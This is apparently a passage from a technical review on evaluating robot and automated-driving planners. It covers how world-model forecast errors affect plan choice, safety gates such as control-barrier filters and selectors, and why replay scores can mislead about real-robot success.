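The cross term, 2ē · (1/K) Σ(e_j − ē), disappears because deviations from an average add up to zero. The first term on the right is the error all candidates share, and the second is the error specific to each action. In the two-plan example from the theory section, predictor 1's error was entirely shared and predictor 2's was entirely action-specific.

A shared error can change the order of the plans when the forecasts are of features, though it could not in that example, where they were of cost. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from a goal at 0, and two plans truly end at 1 and −2. Their costs are 1 and 4. A shared error of +2 moves the forecasts to 3 and 0, with costs of 9 and 0, so the worse plan looks better. In general, a shared error ē changes the cost difference between plans i and j by 2ē · (p_i − p_j). An error of any size leaves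 their order unchanged if it is at right angles to the difference between the two forecasts.

Min and colleagues built two oracle repairs from this split. With p̄ for the average forecast and z̄ for the average outcome, they are:

- the shared repair, p_j − p̄ + z̄, which corrects the average and leaves the action-specific error;
- the action-specific repair, z_j − z̄ + p̄, which corrects the differences between candidates and leaves the shared error.

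They applied both repairs to four world models on four simulated tasks, with 256 starts per task and 300 candidates per start. For each repair, they measured the rank correlation between the planner's cost and the true physical distance from the goal, and the average physical error of the 30 lowest-cost candidates.

The shared error was larger than the action-specific error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, so the action-specific repair left more total error than the shared repair in those 14. It still gave better choices on both measures in six of them. The other ten combinations were inconclusive on at least one comparison, partly because Min and colleagues widened their confidence intervals to allow for 80 comparisons. The shared repair was not clearly better on either measure in any combination.

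In an earlier sample of 64 starts, with a model called DINO-WM on a task with a two-jointed arm, the shared repair removed 92% of the squared error but only raised the rank correlation from 0.633 to 0.635. The action-specific repair removed the other 8% and raised the correlation to 0.836. Because the shared repair uses only a single average from the true information and the action-specific repair uses all 300 outcomes, the comparison shows which errors affect the choice of plan, but not which are easier to fix by training.

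A separate study in the same paper had the opposite result. Using LeWorldModel and 64 starts per task, Min and colleagues selected the best 30 candidates after each repair, averaged their action sequences and executed the average. The shared repair led to better outcomes on the block-pushing task and the arm task, and results on the other two tasks were inconclusive. This study used a different model and different starts, and it executed actions instead of only scoring them. Execution alone did not cause the reversal, because on both tasks the 30 selected candidates were already better on average after the shared repair. So there is no general rule about which part of the error to fix first.

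On the block-moving task, the score itself was the problem. Even when Min and colleagues computed it from the true outcomes, its average rank correlation with physical distance was between −0.04 and 0.04 for all four models. This need not conflict with the gain that Gao and colleagues got from a perfect predictor on the same kind of task, because Min and colleagues took their candidates from the last round of a search, after earlier rounds had narrowed the options.

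### Trying to get the benefit by training

A deployed robot can't use these repairs, because they require the true outcome of every candidate. Min and colleagues therefore tried to reduce the action-specific error by training. They fine-tuned LeWorldModel's predictor in 72 runs, using six training objectives. They tested ordinary fine-tuning and two of the alternatives in closed loop on 256 episodes per task.

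On the arm task, one alternative reduced the action-specific error by 8.4% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the success rate fell by 2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. For both alternatives, the interval for the change in success rate included zero on every task. Gains of a few points are still possible, but the experiment did not confirm any.

On the block-pushing task, ordinary fine-tuning lowered success from 89.1% to 82.4%. An alternative that only made up this loss would look like an improvement if ordinary fine-tuning were the baseline, but it would only match the original model.

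A lower action-specific error can also mislead. If a model gets the direction of an action's effect wrong, it can reduce its squared error by forecasting a smaller effect. On the block-pushing task, fine-tuning with squared error shrank the forecast differences between actions from 71% of their true size to 25% at the longest forecast horizon, without clearly improving their direction. A planner needs the right direction to tell which action brings the block closer to the goal.

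### Traffic forecasts under two planners

The same experiment is more familiar in automated driving, because many systems there have separate predictors and planners. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 15-second scenarios, taken from recorded traffic, in which the car's path conflicted with that of another road user. It paired several predictors with two planners. One planner considers only the most likely forecast for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares for several forecasts at once. Its plans begin identically and then branch, so the car can delay its choice until it is clearer what the others will do.

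The table shows some of the results. The forecast error is the average displacement error of the closest of up to six forecasts. The driving score combines progress, comfort and safety on a scale from 0 to 1, and a scenario scores 0 if the car causes a collision. MTR, Wayformer and Autobot are neural networks, and MTR-Mini is a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters. The simple predictor extrapolates current motion, and the oracle supplies the recorded future.

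| Predictor | Forecast error (m) | Single-forecast planner: collisions | Score | Contingency planner: collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 6 | 0.746 | 1 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 7 | 0.654 | 3 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 6 | 0.697 | 4 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 8 | 0.697 | 1 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 7 | 0.585 | 4 | 0.790 |
| Simple | 1.5–2.9 | 9 | 0.697 | 2 | 0.748 |

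Even with perfect forecasts, the single-forecast planner collided in six of the 50 scenarios (12%), compared with one (2%) for the contingency planner. If both planners were equally likely to collide, a split at least that uneven would occur between 6% and 13% of the time, depending on whether they collided in any of the same scenarios. This is weak evidence on its own, but the contingency planner had fewer collisions with all eight predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues tested, which makes a real difference more likely.

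The collision counts are too small to rank the predictors. The scores are more informative, and they suggest that better forecasts helped the contingency planner, though not consistently. The planner scored lowest with the simple predictor and highest with the oracle, but it scored higher with MTR-Mini than with the full-size MTR, even though MTR-Mini had a slightly larger forecast error.

The single-forecast planner gained little from more accurate forecasts, scoring as well with the simple predictor as with the best neural network. It did worst with Autobot, whose forecasts were the least consistent from one moment to the next. Inconsistent forecasts can make a planner keep changing course, and an error averaged over separate forecasts doesn't measure that inconsistency.

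The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the traffic was identical for every predictor and the oracle's forecasts were always exactly right. Real drivers might have braked or given way, which would have prevented some collisions and made the recorded future a wrong forecast. The experiment therefore shows that a planner can fail to benefit from good forecasts, but its collision rates do not apply to real roads.

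### Adding a world model to an existing policy

Another kind of experiment compares a policy with and without a predictor. In *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a base policy proposes several plans, a world model generates images or video of each plan's predicted outcome, and a second policy uses these to choose a plan. Most of the tests used a vision-language model as the base policy.

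Adding a world model often helped. Success at identifying a partly hidden object rose from 50.3% to 64.8% with the best world model, and success at navigating to the place shown in a photograph rose from 35.4% to 46.5%. These are the best results from many models, so chance probably inflates them a little, but every world model that Zhang and colleagues added to this base policy improved success on both tasks.

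Manipulation success was harder to improve. The best world model raised it from 44.5% to 46.5%, only four more of the 200 episodes. Five video models without extra training scored between 44.0% and 44.5%, so none of them helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to model than a change of viewpoint.

The size of the gain also depended on the base policy. With a weaker manipulation policy, the same best model raised success from 24.0% to 44.7%. This improvement was much larger, but it only brought the weaker policy to the level the vision-language model had reached alone.

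The visual quality of the generated video did not determine how much a model helped. For example, Wan2.1, a video model with 14 billion parameters, reached 58.3% on the recognition task without extra training. SVD, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 61.0% after extra training on recordings of actions and the views that followed them.

Success did tend to rise with what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, measured as the similarity between the generated view and the true view after a given action. Since controllability is also a form of prediction quality, the result means only that an attractive video may be a poor forecast of what an action will do, not that accurate prediction is unimportant.

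SVD's gain over the base policy also depended on computation. When Zhang and colleagues let SVD run 11 times per episode instead of 3, its success on the recognition task rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. The base policy alone had no comparable extra computation, so running it several times on each answer might have produced some of the same gain.

### A world model choosing among a VLA's proposals

Alrasheed and colleagues ran a similar test with better controls. They had π0, a fine-tuned VLA, propose eight action sequences at each step. The world model forecast each sequence's result five steps ahead, and the robot began the sequence whose forecast came closest to a subgoal. The success rate across 16 simulated tasks rose from 65% to 77%. A 95% interval for the gain, treating each task as one observation, is 4 to 22 points.

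Another possible explanation for the result is that the two systems drew actions differently. The VLA on its own drew two separate actions per step, while the combined system carried out two actions from one sequence. A second baseline without a world model also used two actions from one sequence, and it succeeded in 63.8% of episodes. Over the same 320 starts, adding the world model turned 45 of this baseline's failures into successes and two of its successes into failures.

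On the seven tasks with the most room for improvement, an untrained predictor with the same proposals, subgoals and score did worse than the VLA alone, so the subgoals by themselves do not explain the gain. The learned model achieved 82% of the gain from using the simulator as the predictor.

The main limitation is that the subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot in use would not have. The combined system also did more computation than the VLA. A selector can only choose from what the policy proposes, and on tasks with new objects or motions, success rose from 2.5% to only 6.2%.

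### Matched comparisons

To claim that a predictor improves task outcomes, researchers need to run the same policy with and without it, from the same starts and using the same amount of computation. The version without the predictor should receive the same goals and the same number of proposals. It can choose among the proposals at random, by the policy's own confidence, or with an untrained predictor. It can use any leftover computation to sample more proposals.

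Alrasheed and colleagues' experiments show that unequal computation can inflate the measured benefit of a longer forecast. On the eight tasks with distant targets, lengthening the learned model's forecast raised success from 17% to 37% when the planner kept all 100 candidates and used four times the computation. With 25 candidates and equal computation, success rose to 29%. Reporting only the first comparison would have attributed 20 points to the longer forecast instead of about 12.

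Starting both versions from the same states also lets evaluators count the episodes whose outcomes changed. The 45 gains and two losses in the VLA experiment are stronger evidence than two success rates from unrelated episodes would be, because easy and hard starts affect both versions equally.

Comparing a world-model policy with a VLA that makes no forecasts tests more than the predictor, since the two may differ in many other ways. Jena and colleagues recommend running both in the same closed loop and reporting the difference separately for each ability. They expect forecasts to help more when, for example, objects are hidden from view or the task is long.

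Few benchmarks are set up for experiments that change only the predictor. Jena and colleagues surveyed 160 benchmarks and judged that 11 explicitly contrast a VLA with a world-model policy, another 11 (including *World-in-World*) do so partially, and 138 do not. Even the count of 11 explicit contrasts looks too high. Of the seven that the survey names, five score only open-loop predictions or answers, and six date from 2022 or earlier, before the term VLA came into use.

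## Experiments on run-time safety gates

Researchers can test a safety gate the same way they test a predictor, by switching it on and off while keeping the planner, task and starting positions the same. They have to count completed tasks as well as collisions, because a gate that stops the robot may also keep it from finishing the task.

### Monitors, filters and selectors

A monitor checks each step against a rule and records any violation, but never changes what the robot does. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built monitors for 200 simulated household tasks. In one group of tasks, the robot must not carry a container until its lid is on. At each step, the monitor reads the relevant facts from the simulator, such as whether the lid is on, and updates a small state machine. If the robot carries the container too early, the state machine enters a "violated" state that it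 cannot leave. The run continues, so it ends with separate verdicts on the task and on safety.

The gate on Huang and colleagues' robot arm is a filter, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible. Its safe set contains every state x in which the margin to the obstacle, h(x), is zero or more. The gate sends the action closest to the proposed one among those that meet the control-barrier condition given earlier, dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0. If α(h) = kh for some positive k, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −kh, so h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−kt). A margin that starts positive can therefore shrink towards zero but cannot become negative.

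The correction has a simple form when there is one obstacle. Suppose the state changes as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)a, where f describes how the robot would move with no command and g how the proposed action a affects it. The margin then changes at the rate ∇h(x)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)a], where ∇h is the gradient of h. Let c be this rate plus α(h(x)). If c is negative, the proposal breaks the condition and, with b = g(x)ᵀ∇h(x), the filter sends

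ã = a − (c/‖b‖²)b,

which adds just enough motion in the direction that widens the margin and leaves the rest of the command alone.

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) put such a filter on a robot that a person steers with a virtual-reality headset, so the filter corrects human commands instead of a learned planner's. The robot has to operate one switch without touching its neighbour. The filter keeps the tool at least 5 cm from the neighbour and lets the remaining margin shrink by at most 35% in each 0.02-second step. The maximum approach speed therefore falls from 175 mm per second when the tool is 10 mm outside the 5 cm limit to 17.5 mm per second at 1 mm, and to zero at the limit.

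The guarantee holds only if the robot starts in the safe set, h describes the real obstacles, the model of the robot's motion is right and the motors can carry out some action that meets the condition. Distance alone can be a poor choice of h, because a car 5 metres from a wall may already be going too fast to stop. Reachability methods deal with this by giving each state s the value

V(s) = min{h(s), max over a of V(s′)},

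where s′ is the state that follows action a. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, and if it is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* uses a network that estimates a discounted form of this value for each proposed action. If the estimate is too low, it samples other actions and takes the one nearest to the proposal that the network rates as safe.

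A selector accepts a whole plan or replaces it with a fallback. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used one on a car whose planner had learned from 300 hours of human driving. The selector checks whether the car can physically follow the planned path, whether the path breaks a traffic rule, and whether it comes too close to the forecast positions of other road users. If any check fails, the selector generates alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It discards those that fail the same checks and chooses the remaining one closest to the original plan. Because the collision check relies on forecasts, a small forecast error near the limit can still let a bad plan through, as with the 0.24 m clearance in the theory section.

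Vitelli and colleagues tested the selector in closed-loop simulation, counting any approach within 5 cm as a collision. Per 1,000 miles, the selector cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 and uncomfortable braking events from 312.8 to 24.2. But passive episodes, in which the car was behind the recorded driver's position and more than 5 m/s slower, rose from 213.9 to 277.0.

Better imitation did not remove the need for the selector. When Vitelli and colleagues increased the training data from 5 to 300 hours, the planner's average error four seconds ahead fell from 2.52 to 1.18 metres, but its collisions without the selector declined only slowly.

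### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar states

Huang and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm that had to close a drawer or put a sponge in a basket. An obstacle blocked the direct route in every run. They first trained a VLA, π0.5, on demonstrations that went straight to the goal, with obstacles in view but not in the way. The table gives the outcomes of 20 runs per condition on the drawer task.

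| Demonstrations and filter | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct routes, filter off | 0 | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Direct routes, filter on | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Varied routes without obstacles, filter on | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Varied routes round obstacles, filter on | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the direct demonstrations, the filter raised collision-free runs from 0% to 100%, though 20 runs are too few to rule out occasional collisions. It also cut success from 45% (95% interval about 26% to 66%) to 5% (about 1% to 24%), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With demonstrations that took varied routes around obstacles, safe success reached 90%.

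As with compounding error in imitation learning, the loss occurs because the robot leaves the demonstrated path, but here the filter moves it off. Suppose the policy heads straight for the drawer and the filter pushes the gripper to the left of the obstacle. The cameras then show the drawer from a position that no demonstration visited. The policy's next action may be poor, or may point straight back at the obstacle, so that the filter has to correct it again. Each action can satisfy the safety condition while the arm gets no closer to closing the drawer.

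Varied demonstrations help if they cover the states to which the filter sends the robot. Let p₀ be the mix of states in the direct demonstrations, p₁ the mix in the varied ones and p_S the mix that the robot meets with the filter on. If varied demonstrations make up a share β of the data, the distance d between the combined mix p and p_S satisfies

d(p, p_S) ≤ (1 − β)d(p₀, p_S) + βd(p₁, p_S).

The distance d is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. If the varied demonstrations are closer to p_S than the direct ones, adding any number of them brings the training data closer to p_S. But p_S is unknown when the data is collected, and better coverage does not guarantee success, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

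Each condition used the same number of demonstrations, so the gain did not come from more data. When Huang and colleagues cut the additional demonstrations on the sponge task from 150 to 50, safe success was still 50% to 60% with varied routes, compared with 5% with direct ones.

The filter's effect on task success depended on the policy. With the filter on, the success rate of a second VLA, GR00T N1.5, fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task and rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task, where the difference was a single run. Training on varied demonstrations did not remove the need for the filter. When Huang and colleagues switched it off on the sponge task, policies trained on varied routes avoided collision in 65% to 80% of runs with familiar obstacle set-ups, but in only 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

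### Braking along the intended path

Another way to keep the robot in familiar states is to let the gate change its speed but not its path. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, turn each chunk of actions into a path and check it up to 1,000 times a second. For tasks where contact is forbidden, the gate checks whether the robot could take the next short step and then brake to a standstill before reaching anywhere a person could have reached by then. If so, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it follows the last braking motion that passed the check. The policies receive camera images and joint angles but not speeds, so slowing the robot does not give them unfamiliar inputs.

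In one task, a real arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of runs with path-consistent braking and in 43% with a control-barrier filter, which often pushed the arm away from the states in the policy's training data. Across four combinations of policy and task, with 30 runs each, success averaged 80% with braking and 79% without it.

In simulation, too, braking barely changed the success rate, which was 69% to 72% with braking and 70% for the same controller without it. But the original controller, a different one with no safety check, reached 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute most of that gap to inaccuracies in converting gripper positions into joint positions. Comparing the complete safe system with the original controller would have made the gate look responsible for a loss that came mainly from the conversion.

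Braking works when the obstacle will move away. Huang and colleagues' obstacles never moved, so a robot that can only slow down on its intended path would wait in front of them until time ran out. Römer and colleagues designed this braking method for moving obstacles and left fixed ones to future work. The safety guarantee assumes limits on how fast a person can move and how large the position measurement errors can be, and it does not hold if either limit is set too low.

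### Safety through inaction

A robot can avoid violations by doing nothing. Peng and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf VLAs on their household tasks without further training. The VLAs broke no safety rule in 78% to 83% of runs but completed at most 1.8% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the apparently safe runs, the arm never touched a relevant object. Of all the runs in which it did, 30% to 54% broke a rule.

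Peng and colleagues therefore measure engagement, which begins when any part of the arm first touches a relevant object. They charge a violation to the policy only if it happens after that point, so the share of all runs with a violation is

violation rate = engagement × violation rate among engaged runs.

Fine-tuning π0.5 on safe demonstrations raised its engagement from 41% to 84% of runs and lowered violations among engaged runs from 54% to 21%. The violation rate over all runs fell only from about 22% (0.41 × 0.54) to about 18% (0.84 × 0.21), because the robot engaged about twice as often. If engagement had stayed at 41%, the overall rate would have fallen to about 9%.

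For two other policies, the engaged rate fell after fine-tuning but the overall rate rose, from 16.7% to 23.8% for π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. Whether this counts as progress depends on how the robot will be used. The engaged rate measures how safely the policy handles objects, while the overall rate is closer to the harm people nearby would face if they gave the robot the same number of tasks.

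Both rates measure something that the success rate does not. Depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of successful runs after fine-tuning broke a safety rule on the way to the goal. Two of the fine-tuned policies each succeeded in about 32% of runs, but one broke a rule in 24% of all runs and the other in 18%.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Any gate that interrupts the robot, even at random, reduces its exposure to danger. To show that a gate recognises danger, researchers need to compare it with random rejection at the same rate. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a learned selector. The robot's policy proposes 16 commands and generates images of their likely outcome. A small network trained on about 25,000 labelled examples then estimates the risk, and the robot either executes the commands or backs away and tries again.

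On four simulated tasks with randomised scenes, hazards such as collisions and dropped objects occurred in 27.5% of trials without the selector, 25.0% with random rejection and 10.0% with the selector. Task success was 78.8% without the selector and 82.5% with it, a difference of only three trials in 80. Even a perfect detector, which rejected exactly the hazardous commands, left hazards in 3.8% of trials, so rejecting commands could not prevent all of them.

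Prediction made this gate more effective. In a larger run of 400 trials, the hazard rate fell from 27.0% to 16.8% with a selector that did not use the predicted images, and to 10.8% with the full version. The images helped most with slips and falls, which the commands alone seldom reveal. Prediction can therefore help a gate even if it does little to improve the planner's own choices.

A gate can wrongly accept a harmful proposal or wrongly reject a harmless one. Shan and colleagues replayed every proposal the policy made in the closed-loop trials and found that the selector had accepted 18.0% of the hazardous ones and rejected 5.3% of the safe ones. It had missed fewer hazards on a fixed test set containing deliberately constructed ones, where it accepted only 7.5% of the hazardous examples.

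A low rate of wrong rejections can still mean many needless stops, because most proposals are harmless. If 20 of 1,000 proposals were hazardous, a selector with these closed-loop error rates would stop about 16 of them and 52 harmless ones, so roughly three-quarters of its stops would be unnecessary.

### The outcomes to report

The next table lists what an evaluation should report, with hypothetical figures for 100 runs with the gate off and 100 with it on. During the gate-off runs, the gate should still log its decisions but not enforce them.

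| Measure | Gate off | Gate on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success: task done, no violation | 40 | 48 |
| Unsafe success: task done, with a violation | 25 | 5 |
| Safe failure: task not done, no violation | 15 | 42 |
| Unsafe failure: task not done, with a violation | 20 | 5 |
| Engagement: runs in which the robot attempted the task | 95 | 90 |
| Intervention rate: share of proposals altered or rejected | 7% (logged only) | 8% |
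| Wrong acceptances: share of harmful proposals accepted | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong rejections: share of harmless proposals altered or rejected | 5% | 6% |

The first four rows cover every run and add up to 100. Ordinary success falls from 65 to 53, which alone would count against the gate, but safe success rises by eight and runs with a violation fall from 45 to 10. The drawback is that safe failures rise from 15 to 42, though engineers might reduce that increase with more varied demonstrations or a better fallback.

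Wrong rejections are hard to measure with the gate on, because the robot never carries out the rejected proposal. In simulation, evaluators can restore the state and execute that proposal. On a real robot, they can identify some wrong rejections from the silent log, but only where carrying out the suspect proposals is acceptable. Once the gate changes an action, the robot encounters different situations afterwards, so error rates can differ between the two columns even though the gate is the same.

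The intervention rate also depends on the situation. Liu and colleagues' filter altered 8.5% of commands when the humanoid stood in one position and 26.8% when it stood closer to the wall. How long an intervention lasts also matters. In one run, the arm reached a position that the filter's geometry check could not handle, and the arm stayed still for 61 seconds until the operator stepped in. Nothing unsafe happened, but the filter had no time limit or automatic way to recover.

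### A judge independent of the gate

Each of these measures depends on judging whether harm occurred. If that judgement is based on the gate's own log, a run in which the gate fails to recognise a hazard is counted as safe. Wrong acceptances then cannot appear in the results, and a gate with fewer rules may look safer than one with more.

In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) test a safety system on simulated laboratory robots. The system translates written safety rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into checks that pass, modify or block each action. They replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. With correct translations of the rules, the checks caught 54 of the unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged four of the safe ones. With the best automatic translations, the checks caught 41 and wrongly flagged seven.

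Every version missed the same 16 unsafe scenarios because the system lacked the kinds of checks needed to catch them, such as tracking the heat from a reaction. Better translation could not have helped, and the guard's log would have contained no violations for any of them.

In Yang and colleagues' main closed-loop runs, the guard itself counted violations. It altered or blocked at most 0.5% of actions without reducing task success, but its count leaves out any harm it missed. Yang and colleagues used a separate check of the outcome in one test, a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour from a weak policy. In that test, the full guard reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, and success rose from 10% to 40%. This is better evidence that the guard prevented harm, though it covers only one task.

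A gate can also apply the right rules to an incorrect map. Liu and colleagues tested this in a simulated version of their task, in which the humanoid presses a button. They moved the button panel without updating the filter's map. After a sideways shift of 30 mm, the robot still pressed the button safely. After a rotation of 5°, the filter accepted every phase of the task, from approach to withdrawal, but the robot never pressed the button. The simulator revealed the failure because it recorded the button's actual movement. With an updated map, the robot completed the task.

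The old map led to no unsafe contact in these runs, but a map error in another direction could. If a filter keeps the tool 5 cm from a switch but its map places the switch 6 cm too far away, the tool can hit the switch while the log shows a gap of more than 5 cm. A judge that uses the same map will have the same error, even if its code is correct.

The definition of harm needs the same independence. Römer and colleagues report no safe successes with their filter off, but they count a violation whenever the moving robot and the person could have reached the same place, even if they never touched. This measure is suitable for testing whether the gate enforces its rule, but it does not show how often the unfiltered robot would have hit someone.

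In simulation, the judge can use true contacts and positions that the gate does not receive. On a real robot, it can use separate sensors or human observers. Shan and colleagues staged 60 real-robot runs with and without their selector. Two observers who did not know which runs used the selector counted hazards from video, and found 43 without it and 6 with it.

However, people and automatic monitors may not apply the same standard. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real runs under 12 matched conditions, with a monitor judging the simulation and an operator judging the robot. The simulated and real results correlated at 0.88 for safe success but only 0.09 for violations. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, so the comparison cannot separate differences in judging from differences in what the robot did.

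## Replay of recorded data

Replay is the cheapest way to test a planner. Nobody can get hurt, and every version receives the same inputs. But the recording doesn't change in response to what the planner proposes, so the scores provide only limited evidence about success and safety.

### What replay can measure

Replay can measure a predictor's forecast error or an imitating policy's distance from the recorded actions. It can also check a predictor's calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as its probabilities imply. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a predictor gives a 20% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, and pedestrians do so on 350 of them. A planner that relies on those probabilities will take more risk than its engineers intended, even if the predicted positions are close on average.

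Replay can show what share of a planner's proposals a run-time gate would accept. But the result covers only situations that the recorded driver or robot encountered, and the log can't show whether a rejected plan would have hurt anyone.

None of these measures shows the consequences of acting differently. Suppose a recorded driver brakes for a cyclist, who then crosses. A planner running on that log proposes to drive on. Its plan overlaps the cyclist's recorded path, but the cyclist crossed because the car had braked, and might otherwise have waited. The next camera image also comes from where the driver stopped, so the planner never faces the situation its own plan would have created. Replay therefore cannot detect compounding error.

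Statisticians can sometimes estimate how a new policy would perform by giving more weight to recorded runs in which the old policy acted as the new one would. When runs are long, there are seldom enough matching runs. If the old policy chooses the new one's action 90% of the time at each step, the two will agree throughout only about one 100-step run in 38,000.

### Imitation error and real runs on a robot arm

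Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared replay scores with real runs on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. The study covered four kinds of policy: the VLAs SmolVLA and π0.5, a network called ACT that outputs long chunks of actions, and Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise from random numbers step by step. Each kind learned from between 12 and 200 demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints, or saved versions, on 25 demonstrations held back from training, and compared the scores with 930 real runs. The score was

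action error = (1/NHJ) Σ |â − a|,

the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated joint commands, over N frames, J = 6 joints and the H steps that the robot would execute before it replans.

For every kind of policy, more demonstrations brought lower error and more success. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 runs with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. But when Cowling compared the policies with each other, those with lower error usually succeeded less often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas a reliable error measure would give a value near −1. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

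That correlation rests on only five policies, because Cowling counted Diffusion Policy twice, with and without the idle moments at the start of each demonstration. Five policies in random order would give a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The errors are also not quite comparable, because they grow with distance into the future and Cowling measured them over 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 had the same horizon, 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%.

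Most of that gap came from runs in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's runs and in 96% of Diffusion Policy's when its training data included the idle moments, but never with ACT or π0.5. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. They do include an idle period before the first movement, but the right action there is to hold still, so a policy that never moves gets those frames right.

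Removing the idle moments from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, although the replay scores did not predict an improvement. Lighting also contributed to the failure. The room was dimmer during the tests than during the demonstrations, and in brighter light the same Diffusion Policy checkpoints started in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2 of 50.

The error was much more informative about runs in which the arm started. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, its rank correlation with success in those runs was −0.81, compared with −0.18 for how often the arm started. SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded in 71% and 73% of their started runs, which fits their nearly equal errors. The replay error reflected their skill at the task fairly well but did not reveal the separate failure to start.

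However, the amount of training data may explain much of the −0.81. Over all runs, the error predicted a policy's success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and it did not predict which of several checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations would do best. Four SmolVLA checkpoints trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in the random numbers used in training, started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten runs, although their errors differed by only about 1%.

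The choice of error measure also matters. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise added to demonstrations, and their training loss measures how well they do this at every noise level, not the error of the final action. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose to between two and five times its starting value during training, while the action error stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through.

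Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to catch faulty training runs, but not to choose between kinds of policy. To test for the failure to start, Cowling also proposes replaying to each policy the frames in which the arm is still at rest and checking whether its actions would move the arm within a second.

### Scoring the critical moments

An average error can hide the few steps that decide whether a run succeeds, as the theory section showed. It can also penalise harmless differences. An arm can move a bottle along many routes, but its gripper has to line up with the bottle's neck. A policy that takes a different route from the demonstration gets a large error but can still succeed. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts errors only during the parts of a demonstration that decide the outcome.

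An AI agent finds these parts by going through each demonstration's video, first as a whole and then frame by frame around possible boundaries. Its instructions are the same for every task. It marks intervals in which the robot deliberately handles an object, needs precision near a target, or does something visibly difficult or risky.

Two further steps bring the score closer to what the robot would do. If the robot averages overlapping chunks of actions in operation, the test does the same. The test also allows small differences in timing, so that a correct grasp a moment late does not count as a mistake. The error for one frame is

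min over P of (1/|P|) Σ ‖â_p − a_q‖²,

where P is a way of pairing predicted steps p with demonstrated steps q in order, with p and q never more than w steps apart. In the simulated tests w was 1. The final score is the median over all frames in the critical intervals.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues tested 27 VLA checkpoints on a benchmark of 49 simulated tasks. The rank correlation between error and success was −0.61 for ordinary squared error and −0.87 for the new measure. The checkpoint with the lowest squared error had a success rate 42.5 points below that of the best checkpoint, which the new measure correctly ranked first. Most of the improvement came from the intervals, as adding them alone to squared error changed the correlation to −0.78.

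The improvement was largest among five versions of one model trained on 20% to 100% of the data. Ordinary error ranked these versions almost backwards, with a correlation of +0.90, while the new measure had a correlation of −0.70. Both measures ranked the versions perfectly when only the number of training steps varied, and both had a correlation of −0.70 when only the size of the network's action-generating part varied.

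The evidence from a real arm is weaker. The researchers compared four policies on each of four tasks, once in new surroundings and once with new objects. The new measure had a better rank correlation in five of these eight comparisons, an equal one in two and a worse one in one. With only four policies, a random ranking would be perfect one time in 24. Results were less consistent on towel folding and unplugging, where different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations, so a policy could get a higher error because its actions differed from the second person's habits.

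This measure would not have detected Cowling's motionless arm. Leaving out the idle frames stops a policy from scoring well by holding still, but in all the remaining frames the demonstration arm had already started moving.

### Earlier reversals in driving

Driving researchers had already found that closeness to a human path can be a poor guide to how well a planner drives. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports results on nuPlan, a benchmark that scores planners from 0 to 100 on closeness to the recorded path (open loop) and on simulated driving (closed loop). A small network given only the route and the car's own motion, without data on other road users, scored 86 in open loop but 50 to 54 in closed loop. A rule-based planner scored 44 in open loop and 92 to 93 in closed loop.

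They then added a learned correction only to the part of the rule-based plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drove as before, but the planner's open-loop score rose from 44 to 84.

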